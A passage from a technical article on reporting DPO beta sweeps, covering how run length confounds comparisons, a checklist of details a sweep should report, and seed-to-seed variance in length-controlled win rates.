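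Run length can create the same kind of bias. Guo and colleagues also trained on the tenth of UltraFeedback with the highest variance, using the dataset's original labels. The length-controlled win rate was 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Both runs lasted two epochs, so the full-dataset run had about ten times as many updates, and its best beta and learning rate may well have been different. The difference in win rate is also small enough to be noise.

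### What a sweep needs to report

The best beta depends on so many other choices that a published value is of little use without them. A reader who wants to reuse a result needs to know:

- the starting model and what training it had before DPO
- the number of preference pairs, where the responses came from and how long they are in tokens
- the exact loss, including any length normalization or extra terms
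- the optimizer, learning rate schedule, batch size and number of updates, and whether training used LoRA
- the score of every setting, including failed runs, and whether the winner is at the edge of the grid
- the number of seeds per setting and the spread between them
- whether the scores come from the final checkpoint or a selected one
- the benchmark version, judge and comparison model, with response lengths beside the win rates
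- the log-ratio margin in nats and the KL divergence per token

Few sweeps report all of this. Pan and colleagues list the beta values they searched and the best ones, but not the scores of the others, so readers can't tell how much worse 0.1 would have been. Mahadik and colleagues released the scores of every checkpoint, but used one training seed per setting.

In Kruzhilov's repeated runs, the standard deviation of the length-controlled win rate was 1.3 points across four seeds on UltraFeedback at a beta of 0.02, and 2.4 points across eight seeds on HelpSteer3 at 0.01. With that much variation, two single runs would have to differ by about 4 to 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Using four seeds per setting would halve that threshold. These runs used SGD and a small judge model, so the variation may be different in an ordinary AdamW recipe, but a sweep with one seed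 can't measure it.
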